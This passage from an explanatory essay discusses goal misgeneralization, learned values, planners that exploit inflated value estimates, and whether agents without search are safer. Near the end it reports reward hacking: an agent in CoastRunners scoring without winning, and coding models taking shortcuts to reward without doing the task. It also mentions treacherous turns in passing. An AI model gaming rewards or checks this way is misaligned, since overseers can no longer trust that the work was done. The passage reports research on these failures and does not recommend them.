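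Brown and Young explain these preferences with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and training always raises the goal's value to 10. Training on a red cross gives 5 to "red" and 5 to "cross." If the agent then trains on a red plus sign, "red" already supplies 5, so training splits the missing 5 between "red" and "plus," leaving "red" at 7.5, "cross" at 5 and "plus" at 2.5. The agent now values the old goal at 12.5 and the new one at 10, although only the new one earned a reward in the second stage.

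The real agents showed the same three effects: old features kept their value, repeated features gained more, and new features gained less when an old one already predicted the reward. Shape usually mattered more than color, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it is hard to guess which feature an agent will follow without knowing its network and training.

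### Adding a planner to faulty values

Suppose that developers attach a planner to the critic from the two-feature example. The planner predicts movement perfectly, looks a few moves ahead and heads for the state with the highest stored value. One of the states within reach is a dead end between two walls, which never appeared in training:

| State | Coin feature | Wall feature | Stored value | Reward on the next move |
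|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the coin, mid-level | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| At the end wall, no coin | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| In a dead end between two walls | 0 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

The planner goes to the dead end because the value stored for it is so wrong that it exceeds any return the game can give. A trained policy would have no particular tendency to go there.

A planner that searches more is more likely to encounter such errors. If each unfamiliar state independently has a 1% chance of an impossibly high value, a planner that compares ten of them has about a 10% chance of encountering at least one error, and a planner that compares a thousand is almost certain to. Such errors probably also explain the poor results of one-step search in Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban test.

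Counting real rewards during the search helps only partly. The coin then scores 10 and the end wall 9, but the dead end still scores higher than the coin. A search that reached the end of the level and used no stored values would reliably choose the coin if it used the true reward. A learned reward predictor, like the one in MuZero, could fail to distinguish the coin from the wall, as the critic did.

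Attaching a planner could also change which wrong goal the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues' actor ran through the wall, but a planner that maximized their critic's values would probably stop at the wall.

The errors can be worse than a missed coin. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that infers a user's preferences from past flight bookings and then picks the flight with the highest inferred score. The user's actual weights are −5 per stop, −1 per unit of price and −3 for flying at night. In the past bookings, she accepted night flights to avoid a stop, and weights of −5, +1 and +2 fit those choices equally well. Suppose the assistant has learned these weights and must choose between a nonstop day flight priced at 3 and a nonstop night flight priced at 9. It scores them 3 and 11 and books the night flight. By her own weights, they score −3 and −12. A longer list of flights gives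 the assistant more chances to find an even worse one.

### Whether agents without search are safer

Millidge argues that amortized agents are probably safer than direct optimizers. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behavior. An amortized agent's behavior is limited by how its network generalizes, and Millidge expects that more training will mostly make it fit its data better. If the data contain little dangerous behavior, that should make the agent safer. Millidge accepts that the agent might still generalize badly. Training might also produce a direct optimizer inside the network, but Millidge expects a fixed number of layers to make that difficult.

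One reader of Millidge's essay objected that everything can be described as modeling a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system harmless. Another pointed out that a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, so more computing power lets it explore more and can bring unwanted strategies into that data. Several thought that a direct optimizer could form inside a network, and one noted that nobody knows what kind of network it would need. Later work on Sokoban supports the view that such an optimizer could form, since even a network without memory formed a plan within a single pass.

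CoinRun fits one part of Millidge's argument, since the agent stayed close to its training behavior and kept running right in the test. But running right was also how it failed, because repeating what worked before is only safe while it still achieves what the developers want.

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* gives another reason not to focus only on search. Demski uses "selection" to mean generating options, evaluating them and keeping the best, as gradient descent does with weights and a chess engine does with moves. Control means steering along a single path, without being able to go back and try a different action. Thermostats and plants are both controllers, and a plant can reach complicated outcomes without explicitly representing them. A chess program is also a controller, but it uses selection to choose its moves.

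The 2019 definition of an optimizer covers only selection. Demski thinks that controllers also deserve attention, and that things become agent-like before they contain a search. A powerful controller might be severely misaligned, "but not through explicitly planned treacherous turns," in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. Demski cautions that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

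CoinRun's agent is at least a controller, since it reacts to each obstacle and keeps moving right. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization also covers controllers, because it depends only on whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of reactions. They tested the definition on simulated paths in a grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The calculation doesn't show how the system chose its path.

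Matthew Barnett, whose proposal inspired the keys-and-chests experiment, argues that harmful generalization needs no internal search. In his example, a program learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red in training. It might learn many separate rules for firing its thrusters based on where the red ground is, and a way to switch between them. It would then land skillfully in the wrong place if the landscape had red ground elsewhere. Barnett thinks even very complex agents could work like this, although some of their rules might involve search. Others doubted that such rules could make an agent very capable, because an agent that predicts consequences can adapt before experiencing them.

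*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a readable policy that supports Barnett on the narrower point. It trained a decision tree, a fixed series of if-then tests, to reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree solved the training task but had not learned the general goal, and training on randomized levels fixed this. Such a tree is too small to contain a hidden search. But because it was trained on only one layout, it may have stored a route more than a goal, so CoinRun is the better example of skill that carries over to new levels.

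### Which risks depend on search at run time

Limiting search to training makes novel, extreme plans less likely. Without a planner, the agent in the two-feature example would have no reason to seek out the dead end. Any new danger would have to come from how its learned responses generalize to an unfamiliar situation. That can still go badly, but it doesn't involve searching thousands of options for the one with the most inflated value. Long-term deception also seems harder for an agent that can't work out the consequences of being caught, although training could reward deceptive habits directly.

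Extra computing power at run time matters less too. A network without memory gives the same move probabilities for the same screen however long it runs, so a faster computer makes it quicker but no more capable. A program that searches can become much stronger with more computing power, as Jones found in Hex. An agent without an added search program can also benefit, as the Sokoban planner did when it solved more levels with extra time. Any protection is lost if someone later attaches a planner to the network.

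Wrong goals don't depend on run-time search, and they can do more damage than incompetence. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. Acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. In another experiment, an agent that was still learning got better at chopping down trees before it learned to leave some standing. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, it wiped out the trees permanently.

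An agent also doesn't need run-time search to carry out a harmful habit it learned in training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose designers expected players to win the race. Researchers rewarded an agent for the game's score, and it learned to keep scoring without winning. The mistake was in the reward, not in how the agent generalized. The search through possible strategies took place during training, so the agent could run the stored strategy afterward without planning.

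Something similar can happen in models trained on coding tasks. The online post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that its models learned many ways of getting a reward without doing the task properly. It describes a toolkit of strategies for particular contexts and a slight preference for using them over honest attempts. The models sometimes didn't take shortcuts obvious to the researchers, and they showed almost no other misaligned behavior. Both findings fit the idea that stored habits are limited by past training. But the models sometimes found new shortcuts in unfamiliar environments, so a list of the tricks seen in training would not cover everything they might do.
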